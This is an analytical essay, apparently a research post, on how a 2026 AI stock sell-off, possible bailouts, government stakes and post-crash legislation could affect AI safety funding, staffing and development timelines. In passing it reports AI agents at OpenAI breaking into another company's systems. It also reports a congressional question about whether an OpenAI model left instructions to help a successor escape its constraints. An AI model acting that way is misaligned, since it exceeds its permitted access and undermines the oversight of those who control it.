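On 29 October, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies, which the Congressional Progressive Caucus announced in *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The text (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency loans from the Fed, debt guarantees and injections of public money, whether for AI companies or for the financial firms that lent to them. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy without giving the largest technology companies more power. Federal help would go to workers, pensioners and others harmed by the crash.

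If the bankruptcy courts followed the rule about market power, the leading developer could not simply buy its failed rivals' chips. The crash would then delay the frontier by more, which could lengthen the window for safety work.

The resolution only states an opinion, so it would bind nobody even if the House passed it, and it lapses when the new Congress meets in January. But Democrats will then control the House. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects Maxine Waters, who led the resolution with Greg Casar, to chair the committee that oversees financial rescues. Some conservatives agree with the resolution, and Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to adopt the same position.

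Such opposition can collapse in a crisis. In September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

The Fed could also act without a vote in Congress. Since 2010 the law has barred it from making an emergency loan to rescue a single failing company, but with the Treasury's approval it can still set up lending programmes open to many borrowers. In 2020 it bought the bonds of hundreds of companies and asked for little in return. A similar programme would help hyperscalers and data-centre owners borrow again. This seems more likely than a direct payment to OpenAI, and it would give the government almost no opportunity to demand safety measures.

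### Has a rescue already begun?

Some critics say it has. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (The Nation), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a company money or guarantees. A covert one helps it through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competitors, and so conceals who benefits.

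Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects, as a covert bailout because it helps companies build data centres. They also point out that the SEC, the financial regulator, exempted some data-centre debt from important rules, which makes risky loans easier to package and sell. On 12 November, a week after the first big fall in share prices, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

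The bill is the least convincing of these examples. Senators introduced it on 30 September, before the sell-off, and it covers much more than AI. Its supporters say it makes data centres pay for their own energy. It passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176, and President Trump said he would sign it, according to Semblen's *Congress Passes Permitting Bill, Sends to Trump* (2026). Quicker permits are of little use to a company that can't borrow, so the bill would not prevent a crash. It could shorten the recovery, though, because developers could connect new sites sooner once funding returned.

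The liability limits affect safety more directly than the SEC's exemption, which has more to do with funding. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a financial reason to test them carefully. Relief from that liability would save a struggling company money but weaken this incentive.

### Government stakes in AI companies

The federal government may also become a part-owner of the leading AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid dividends to American households. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested each leading AI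 company give the government 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake of 50%.

Exchanging public money for shares has a recent precedent. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares.

A company receives no cash when it donates shares to the government, so the donation does not rescue it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi 2026) notes that government ownership could create a conflict of interest for regulators. If a government fund owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $5 billion and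 might reduce households' dividends.

A 50% stake would make the financial side of that conflict ten times as large, but it could also give the government enough votes to choose directors and order safety measures itself. A 5% stake gives the government a reason to protect the company but very little control over it. For safety, a small stake without special rights may be worse than either a controlling stake or none.

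### What would a rescue do to the window?

A rescue that only restored spending would shorten the window compared with a crash that ran its course. The earlier estimate was that a two-year stop in compute growth would delay AI by nine months to two years. If a rescue restarted that growth after six months, the delay would be only about two to six months. Compared with the full two-year stop, the safety field would lose 7 to 18 months of work at its present level of effort.

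The rescue could make up for this by funding or requiring more safety work, so its terms matter at least as much as its size. Over three years, it would have to raise safety effort, compared with no rescue, by 19% to 50% of the present level. Preventing a 30% cut in safety budgets would be enough at the lower end of that range, but not at the upper end.

Governments do not always use the power that a rescue gives them. On 13 October 2008, the US Treasury called in the heads of nine large banks, who agreed that day to take a combined $125 billion. In return, the Treasury received shares that paid 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years, and the right to buy more. It imposed some limits on executives' pay but did not require the banks to lend the money, and most of its shares gave it no vote on how the banks were run.

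A separate law introduced stricter rules in 2010. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that by then many voters had concluded that the government had saved the bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves.

The car industry faced much tougher terms. The Bush administration lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion in December 2008, on condition that they produce plans to become viable. Three months later the Obama administration rejected both plans and made General Motors replace its chief executive. It then put both companies through bankruptcy and took about 61% of the new General Motors.

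In May 2009, during these negotiations, President Obama announced national fuel-economy rules that would require new vehicles to average 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. Executives from car makers that had fought such rules for years stood beside him. General Motors and Chrysler could hardly oppose the government that was keeping them in business, but they also had other reasons to agree. Congress had already ordered higher standards in 2007, and the companies feared having to meet separate rules in California. Ford and Toyota, which were not part of the rescue, also accepted the new rules.

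Chrysler's rescue included a condition that could be a useful model for AI. The Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of Chrysler at first and could earn another 15% by meeting three targets, one of which was to build a car in the United States that got at least 40 miles per gallon. A government could set similar terms for an AI developer, releasing money only as the company strengthened its security or let outside experts test its models.

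Attaching safety conditions to a rescue would pose two difficulties. The first is that there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, whereas fuel economy is easy to measure. A rescue could still require things that officials can check, such as secure data centres, access for inspectors or a fixed share of compute for safety research. The second is that there may be little time to negotiate. The government spent about five months negotiating over the car companies, but only a few hours persuading the banks. If an AI developer or its lenders were days from collapse, officials would have to use whatever safety terms they had already drafted.

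The government's influence also fades once it sells its shares. The Treasury sold the last of its General Motors stock in December 2013. In 2020 the Trump administration weakened the later fuel-economy rules, and General Motors sided with the administration in court against California. AI companies could recover much faster than car makers did, so safety conditions that ended once the companies repaid the government might expire before transformative AI arrived.

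## Would safety work lose its own money and staff?

If a rescue came with safety conditions, someone would have to check that the companies met them. Many of the people best able to do this work for nonprofits that depend on AI fortunes. In July, for example, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the CEO, Alexander Berger, says that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

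### Who pays for it?

Frontier developers, philanthropists and governments pay for nearly all safety work, and the developers disclose the least about their spending. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. It does not list safety separately, so outsiders could not use those figures to detect a cut in safety spending.

Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) compared the money going into safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These counts are rough because there is no agreed definition of a safety job. If each person cost $2 million a year in pay and compute, which is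 only a guess, the total would be about $750 million a year.

Philanthropists probably spend more than that. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and estimates what each will give this year. The largest six are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
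| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Rich donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own investments |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m | More than a dozen donors, none from big AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype |

Together, the 13 gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with a little double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

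Several of these funders invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and the foundation now called Macroscopic also took part, as did Eric Schmidt, whose own foundation also pays for safety research. It's unclear how much of those stakes they still hold, but Anthropic's success may have enriched several of the field's main donors at once.

Governments depend on taxes instead, and they can borrow when taxes fall. A safety institute costs so little compared with a national budget that its funding probably depends more on politics than on revenue. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023, a year when its economy barely grew. Cuts also tend to come late. After the 2008 crisis, Britain waited until 2010 to announce deep spending cuts, and it then froze its science budget while cutting other departments'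 budgets by an average of 19%. But some government programmes rely on AI companies. According to Manifund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the British institute's £27 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Todd's warning

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a crash in AI shares could hurt safety work even if AI kept improving. Nvidia's shares had lost more than half their value several times, and option prices implied about a 15% chance of this happening again within a year. Many safety donors owned shares in Meta or Anthropic. Other speculative investments, such as cryptocurrencies, would probably fall at the same time, so donors' wealth might halve.

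People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. Todd feared that each problem would make the others worse. Funding cuts would close projects and damage morale, which would lead to infighting, then hostile press coverage and even lower morale. But he expected the funding shortage to be milder than the field's shortage in 2023.

Todd thought a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. Part of that change would only correct his earlier forecast, so the fall itself would cause a shorter delay.

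Longer timelines could also deepen the funding cut. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and plans to spend it over the five years before transformative AI, at $2 billion a year. If a crash halves the fortune and leads the donor to plan for seven years instead, spending drops to about $700 million a year, a cut of 64% rather than 50%.

Todd had about half his share investments in AI companies. Some donors deliberately hold such shares so that they will have the most money if AI advances quickly, a strategy called mission hedging. Todd argued that if AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%, they would outperform the market about tenfold, and a donor who had sold AI shares would miss most of that gain. One reader objected that donors with AI shares might hesitate to support limits on AI. Another suggested investments that gain when AI shares fall, since a crash would give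 donors more time to use the money.

Mission hedging provides the most money when the window is shortest, but money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because grantees need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason for donors to hold at least some assets whose value doesn't rise and fall with AI.

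### What has changed since 2024

Safety funding has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people. Its count is narrower than Manifund's. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

This growth provides some protection. If a crash halved the $1.85 billion that the 13 funders expect to give this year, they would still give over 60% more than in 2025. But some of the people hired with this year's money would lose their jobs. The training organisation BlueDot Impact grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

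Multi-year grants would limit the damage at first. Redwood has more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI has $68 million for three. A crash in 2027 might therefore have little visible effect until those grants come up for renewal in 2028 or 2029. That is late in a five-year window, when safety work may be most valuable.

The growth is also partly a bet, because Coefficient Giving wants organisations to expand now so that they can use new donations that may arrive later. It is making the same bet in global health, where its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that much of the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never appear. Its existing money has grown too. Coefficient Giving reports that the available assets of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, rose by about 50% between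 the end of 2023 and late 2025. Coefficient Giving also relies less on Moskovitz and Tuna than it did. Berger reports that other donors supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more it directed to all causes in 2025.

Much of the new funding would come from Anthropic. It has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund and matches employees' share donations by up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that these commitments were worth about $156 billion on the day the shares were listed and $144 billion four days later. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but this promise is not binding.

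Only part of the $156 billion will go to AI safety. If donors gave away a tenth of it each year and a twentieth of those gifts went to safety, the field would receive $780 million a year, more than all 13 funders gave in 2025. If the share price halved, the field would receive $390 million a year.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. A crash before then would shrink the donations before any charity received them.

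This autumn's sell-off partly tested Todd's argument, and Anthropic's shares did not follow the rest of the market. They fell on 23 November, when the Nasdaq jumped by about 6%. The next day they dropped below their $83 listing price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 25 November they rose while data-centre and chip shares fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). On 3 December they gained 8.3% and closed at a record (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*).

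So a crash in chip shares need not make safety donors poorer. But two weeks of trading are not much evidence, and a general loss of faith in AI would probably lower Anthropic's value too. The donors' wealth used to depend on technology shares broadly and now depends on Anthropic.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety researchers have already lost a large funder suddenly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund with his colleagues, with AI safety among its main causes. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grants, and FTX went bankrupt the next day.

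Some grantees never got their money, and others had to give it back. Effective Ventures, the charity that 80,000 Hours was then part of, agreed to repay about $27 million to FTX's creditors.

The other big funder also had less money to draw on, because Meta's shares lost 64% of their value in 2022 and reduced Moskovitz's fortune. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited stranded FTX grantees to apply to it, but it also paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks until January 2023 and then set a higher standard for them. It took over a Future Fund essay contest about the future of AI but offered $225,000 in prizes, while the Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for a single entry.

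Safety funding recovered quickly after FTX's bankruptcy because an AI boom was beginning. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy. Over the next year, Britain set up its taskforce, frontier developers started a joint safety fund of more than $10 million, and Meta's share price almost tripled. The boom made up for much of the damage from FTX's failure, which was part of a cryptocurrency crash. If AI itself crashed, the field would have to replace lost funding from other sources.

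FTX had also bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares in 2022. Its administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The shares would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars today. A foundation that owned them and had no debts could have kept them through the slump. The Future Fund was risky to rely on because its promises depended on the wealth of a company that could go bankrupt.

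### Did companies cut safety teams first?

Technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, including trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse and harmful posts, and ethics teams, who advised engineers on the effects of new products. Few of these companies did research on catastrophic risks, so little of what they cut was that kind of work.

Job cuts at Twitter affected some safety teams much more than others. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within days. The head of trust and safety said his department had lost only about 15%, but Musk cut almost the entire team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms. Twitter later told Australia's online-safety regulator that by May 2023 its trust-and-safety workforce had fallen by 30%, and the number of trust-and-safety engineers by 80%. Musk said the company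 as a whole had shrunk by about 80%.

In 2020, Microsoft had a team of about 30 people who helped engineers apply the company's ethical principles. It cut the team to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, mostly by moving people elsewhere. It closed the team in March 2023, during layoffs of less than 5% of its workforce, but kept a separate office that wrote its rules for responsible AI. Meta disbanded a team of about two dozen people who studied the possible harms of its products, two months before it laid off 13% of its staff.

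These companies did not always cut safety staff more than other staff. They protected large departments that kept the product running and cut small teams that gave advice, such as ethics advisers. In an AI developer, the people who block misuse and test models before release resemble the protected departments, because the company can't sell anything without them. Researchers studying how to control much more capable future systems are more like the ethics advisers. A developer could therefore keep most of its safety staff while dropping the work that matters most for transformative AI.

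### Cheaper researchers and cheaper compute

A slump could also help safety groups hire. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it gives its grantees extra money for compute and for salaries competitive with AI companies'. When people are scarcer than money, losing funding does less harm than it seems, especially if the same crash lowers the salaries needed to hire them.

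Suppose a crash cuts safety budgets by 30% but also lowers the cost of researchers and compute by 20%. The field could then do only 87.5% as much work (0.7 / 0.8), a loss of 12.5%. A nine-month delay would more than make up for a 12.5% loss of effort over three years, but not for a 30% loss.

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes in shares that the company hands over gradually, so a crash in the share price reduces what the researcher gives up by leaving. An employee who is due $10 million of shares over four years gives up $2.5 million a year by moving to a nonprofit. If the share price falls by 80%, that drops to $500,000 a year. Governments might also benefit. Berger told Smith that their safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

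Recessions have probably also led able people who would normally have taken better-paid jobs to become teachers. The economists Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West found that teachers in Florida who started work during recessions raised their pupils' maths scores more than other teachers did. But schools kept hiring during those recessions, and AI safety groups may not do so in a downturn.

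The field's reputation could affect recruitment as much as pay does. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a crash many funders would move on and talented young people would avoid the field, although researchers would have more time. It treats AI companies' weak profits as a sign that language models will not lead to AGI, an inference that looks less convincing after this year's progress. One reply points out that surviving companies such as Google could choose among failed rivals' researchers. Safety groups would have to compete with the strongest developer for those researchers, so they would need money available at the worst point of the slump.

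Foundations with large endowments could fund safety work through a downturn. Suppose one has $20 billion and spends $1 billion a year. If a crash halves its assets, it can still spend $1 billion a year for three years and have $7 billion left, even if its investments earn nothing. A foundation that expects transformative AI soon has little reason to save the money for later.

American foundations behaved somewhat like this in the financial crisis. They lost about a sixth of their assets in 2008, according to the Foundation Center, but cut their giving by only about 2% in 2009. The main safety donors could lose a much larger share of their wealth because their investments are less varied. They must also choose, as other foundations did not, between spending through the slump and stretching their money over a longer window, as in the earlier example. Steady spending would do far more to preserve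 research teams.

### Signs that developers were cutting safety

The simplest sign would be a proportionally larger cut to safety staff than to other staff. If a developer with 3,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, laid off 600 people, a proportionate cut would eliminate 20 safety jobs. Losing 40 would mean that safety staff were cut at about twice the rate of the rest of the company. The count would also have to include people moved to other work, because Microsoft's ethics team lost most of its members that way.

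Safety's share of compute would be more revealing than staff numbers, because a safety team can keep all its staff and still be unable to run experiments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. This happened during a boom, so a safety cut during a slump may have more to do with competition than with lack of money. Judging the cause would require figures from before the slump.

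Outsiders could also watch how long companies test each model before release and whether they keep publishing research with no immediate use in their products.

OpenAI's revenue was flat this autumn, while Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale. If OpenAI reduces the fraction of staff and compute it devotes to safety over the next year and Anthropic does not, that would be some evidence that companies short of money cut safety first. Both companies would have to publish these figures for anyone to make the comparison.

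## Do economic crises lead to stricter regulation?

A law could require AI developers to publish staff and compute figures that would show whether they were cutting safety work. People who want stricter laws disagree about whether a crash would help pass them. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post from early 2025, calls preparing for one "our best bet" for restricting AI companies. Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, predicts that a crash would discredit people who had warned of rapid AI progress, even though that progress would continue.

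### The case for acting in a crash

According to the forum post, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and risked losing users to cheaper models. If investors stopped covering the losses, executives would be too busy saving their companies to fight off campaigns against them. Journalists would turn on companies they had praised, and the public would be angry about the wasted money. Artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and the families of people targeted by deepfakes already have separate complaints about AI, and a crash might bring them together.

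The alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm governments but not catastrophic. Nobody can predict when one will happen. A convincing accident would also mean that AI was already very powerful, and the industry might by then have enough money and political support to keep developing supposedly safer versions.

The post concedes that people would ridicule talk of powerful AI after a crash, so campaigners would need other grounds for restricting it. Supporters of this approach have suggested limits on compute, bans on taking training data without permission, protections for workers, and making developers pay for the harm their products do. A strict compute limit would lengthen the window whatever reason legislators gave for it, while worker protections might not change it.

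Commenters doubted that a crash would weaken the companies enough. Google has huge profits from other businesses, Microsoft and Amazon could rescue the developers they had backed, and a stronger company would buy any that failed. Developers can also cut research spending quickly and keep selling their existing models. One commenter expected outrage only from investors, who are used to losses. The reply was that nobody spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on research without expecting a profit, and that the failure of one leading developer would make investors doubt the others.

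Anthropic's record share sale during the sell-off supports one of the commenters' claims, that a slump can leave some AI companies rich. Anthropic and Google could still afford plenty of lobbyists if a crash ruined OpenAI but spared them.

Campaigners would do better in a crash confined to AI than in a general recession, when donors have less to give, people who fear for their jobs have less time to protest, and legislators have more urgent problems than AI.

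### The case for keeping quiet

Leicht thinks AI investment is partly a bubble on top of a real trend. Some investors are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, others that every country will build its own data centres, and they can't all be right. When those who bet wrong sell, nervous investors sell too. Politicians then lose their enthusiasm for AI, which frightens investors further, because the industry relies on governments for permits, lenient copyright rules and contracts. The largest developers would carry on, since they have already arranged most of their compute for the next few years.

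Leicht thinks AI policy experts would suffer more, because they earned their reputations by being right that AI would advance faster than most people expected. A crash would look like proof that they were wrong, and policymakers could look back at the experts' old memos. Proposals about catastrophic risk would be especially vulnerable because they depend on the belief that AI will become far more capable. Government policies to promote AI would lose credibility too, and populists would find it easier to ignore experts altogether.

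Leicht advises anyone whose case relied on rapid AI progress to go quiet after a crash and resume when interest returns. It might be true that share prices can fall while capabilities rise, but repeating this would only remind people of the earlier predictions.

Leicht and the forum post both predict public anger, and both expect warnings about very powerful AI to fail to persuade people. They disagree about whether laws passed in anger would do any good. Leicht fears that crude restrictions would displace careful ones, whereas the forum post supports almost anything that holds the companies back. They also differ on how much a crash would delay AI. If the delay is short, as Leicht expects, safety advocates have little time to spend keeping a low profile.

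Some critics already make arguments like the one Leicht feared. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the alarm of mid-September "mass panic" and suggested that the developers' real reason for wanting a slowdown could be their finances. If a developer ran out of money soon after asking for a slowdown, many more people would believe this.

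So far, though, warnings about AI have gained attention while AI shares have fallen. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November, five days after the worst week ended, that four senators were demanding new restrictions. They were responding to news that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared the companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. This is only weak evidence against Leicht, because funding for AI has not collapsed and the models are still visibly improving. If a crash followed disappointing models, the same employees might be ignored.

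### What Congress did after earlier crashes

The strictest American financial laws followed crashes, but not closely.

| Law | Months after share prices peaked | What had happened just before |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, 1933 | 44 | A new president took office 12 weeks earlier |
| Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | 57 | Two years of Senate hearings on Wall Street |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 28 | WorldCom admitted to false accounts five weeks earlier |
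| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 33 | A new president proposed reforms 13 months earlier |

American share prices fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932, but Congress did not pass the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 until Franklin Roosevelt was president. By then a Senate inquiry had revealed that one of the largest banks had sold its customers bonds it had good reason to distrust. The 1933 act made companies disclose their finances when they sold new shares or bonds, and let buyers sue over false statements. The 1934 act extended disclosure to shares already trading, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and let the Federal Reserve limit how much investors could borrow to buy shares.

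These acts dealt with real abuses and with one cause of the crash, which was that many investors had bought shares mostly with borrowed money. They did nothing about bank runs, which caused much of the damage in the Depression. Congress passed a separate law in June 1933 to insure people's deposits.

Sarbanes-Oxley fit its crisis less well. The dot-com and telecom crash began in March 2000, but Congress did little about corporate accounting until Enron, an energy company that had kept much of its debt off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. Even then, it was unclear whether a strong bill would pass. In June 2002 the telecom company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its profits by $3.8 billion, and a month later the Senate approved the final bill 99–0. The law required chief executives to vouch for their companies' accounts, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting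 to the companies they audited, and created a board to inspect auditors. These measures addressed the frauds but not the overbuilding, because honest accounts would not have corrected investors' mistaken belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year.

Dodd-Frank came closest to addressing the causes of the crisis that prompted it. It required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, moved much of the trade in derivatives into clearing houses, and gave regulators a way to wind up large financial firms that were failing. But Congress left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government had taken over in 2008, largely unreformed. It also left hundreds of rules for regulators to write. One of the best known, which limits banks' trading with their own money, wasn't finished until December 2013. Congress loosened parts of the act in 2018.

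If new laws took similarly long after the Nasdaq's record high on 6 October 2026, they would pass between early 2029 and mid-2031. That is late in a five-year window and may be too late. These intervals are also longer than the estimated delay from a two-year stop in compute growth, so the delay could be over before Congress passed anything.

These laws are also famous because they passed, and crises that led to little regulation are easier to overlook. On 19 October 1987 American shares lost more than a fifth of their value, and Congress responded three years later with a modest law on market supervision. After FTX collapsed in 2022, Congress passed no major law on cryptocurrency until 2025, and much of the industry wanted that law. A slump can even lead Congress to loosen regulation. In 2012, with unemployment still above 8%, it passed the JOBS Act, which let smaller companies raise money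 with fewer disclosures.

### Why some crises produce laws and others don't

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run mostly independently of one another.

In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that the government should solve. A disaster or a worsening statistic can do this quickly. Meanwhile, in the second, specialists in universities, agencies and lobby groups develop proposals, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The third process is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests.

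Major change becomes likely when someone attaches a ready proposal to a pressing problem at a time when politicians want to act. Such moments are short because attention moves on, officials leave, or people decide the government has already dealt with the matter.

This fits the financial laws well. The crash of 1929 exposed a problem, but the political will to address it came with Roosevelt. The drafters then worked quickly because they could borrow from British company law and American states had been regulating share sales since 1911. In 2000 the chairman of the SEC tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services but settled for a weaker rule, which Sarbanes-Oxley later strengthened. In 2007, a year before the worst of the crisis, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Dodd-Frank later created one.

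Kingdon's account doesn't predict when the three processes will meet, so it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. But it shows a weakness in Leicht's advice. If safety advocates go quiet after a crash, legislators may not hear from them when looking for proposals. Advocates could reduce this risk by preparing measures that don't depend on a forecast, such as whistleblower protections and a duty to report dangerous incidents, which legislators who think AI is overrated might still vote for.

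### Would the new rules cover catastrophe?

A financial crash draws attention to financial problems, so it would most likely lead to financial laws. A resolution that House Democrats introduced in October, mainly to oppose a rescue of AI companies, suggests what such laws might cover. The announcement by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026), warns about trillions of dollars of debt, opaque private lending, share valuations close to those of the 1990s bubble, and executives who commit fraud. Laws based on these complaints would make companies report their data-centre leases more fully, or limit deals in which a chipmaker finances its own customers, but they wouldn't require anyone to check whether a model could escape human control.

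Financial rules could still lengthen the window by accident. If hyperscalers found it harder to keep data-centre debt off their books because of new regulations, they would probably build less.

Existing securities law may also bring out some information about safety, now that Anthropic's shares are listed. A listed company must tell investors about the main risks to its business, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. That law might therefore give some protection to an employee who revealed that a developer had misled investors about a dangerous model, but perhaps not to one who revealed a danger the company had not lied about.

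Kingdon found that advocates often have a favourite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Dodd-Frank, for example, contains a section on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups were financing themselves through mining. The section had nothing to do with the banking crisis, but senators had introduced a similar bill in 2009, and Dodd-Frank was a large bill that was going to pass. Safety advocates could attach their rules to a law on AI debt in the same way, if a few legislators cared enough to insist. A crash alone would probably lead to rules about fraud and borrowing. It would lead to rules about catastrophic risk only if something else had already made legislators worry about that risk.

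### Politics moved the markets

In late 2026 legislators were already worried about AI for reasons that had little to do with share prices. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats had asked, among other things, whether one of OpenAI's models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Edelson (2026) reported in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that by mid-September the dangers of AI were an election issue and President Trump was attacking those who wanted restrictions.

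In several cases, the prospect of restrictions caused the fall in share prices. The September fall followed AI executives' calls for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The fall of 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, came partly from fears that the Democrats' victory would delay data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). An observer could easily conclude that a crash produced the new rules that followed it, when investors had sold because they expected those rules.

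The sell-off probably had little effect on the election, because the Nasdaq reached its record only four weeks before the vote and its largest falls came afterwards. The size of the Democrats' victory matters more for regulation. The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they could end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests. But in an NBC exit poll quoted in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

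### What the new Congress could do

In August, Democrats could ask AI executives to testify under oath but needed the Republican Speaker to compel them. That will change when Democrats gain control of the committees in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which have to be consistent with what they tell Congress and state prosecutors. Tougher oversight could therefore inadvertently lead companies to promise less.

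Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even on Hashim's highest figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies are becoming less hostile to regulation.

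Congress's response to social media is a discouraging precedent. After the 2016 election, it debated the issue for years without passing any meaningful regulation, as the journalist Casey Newton points out in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and widespread public anger, but legislators never agreed on a proposal. AI legislation has the advantage that proposals already exist. Hashim expects the law to be a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and legislators can also copy text from state laws.

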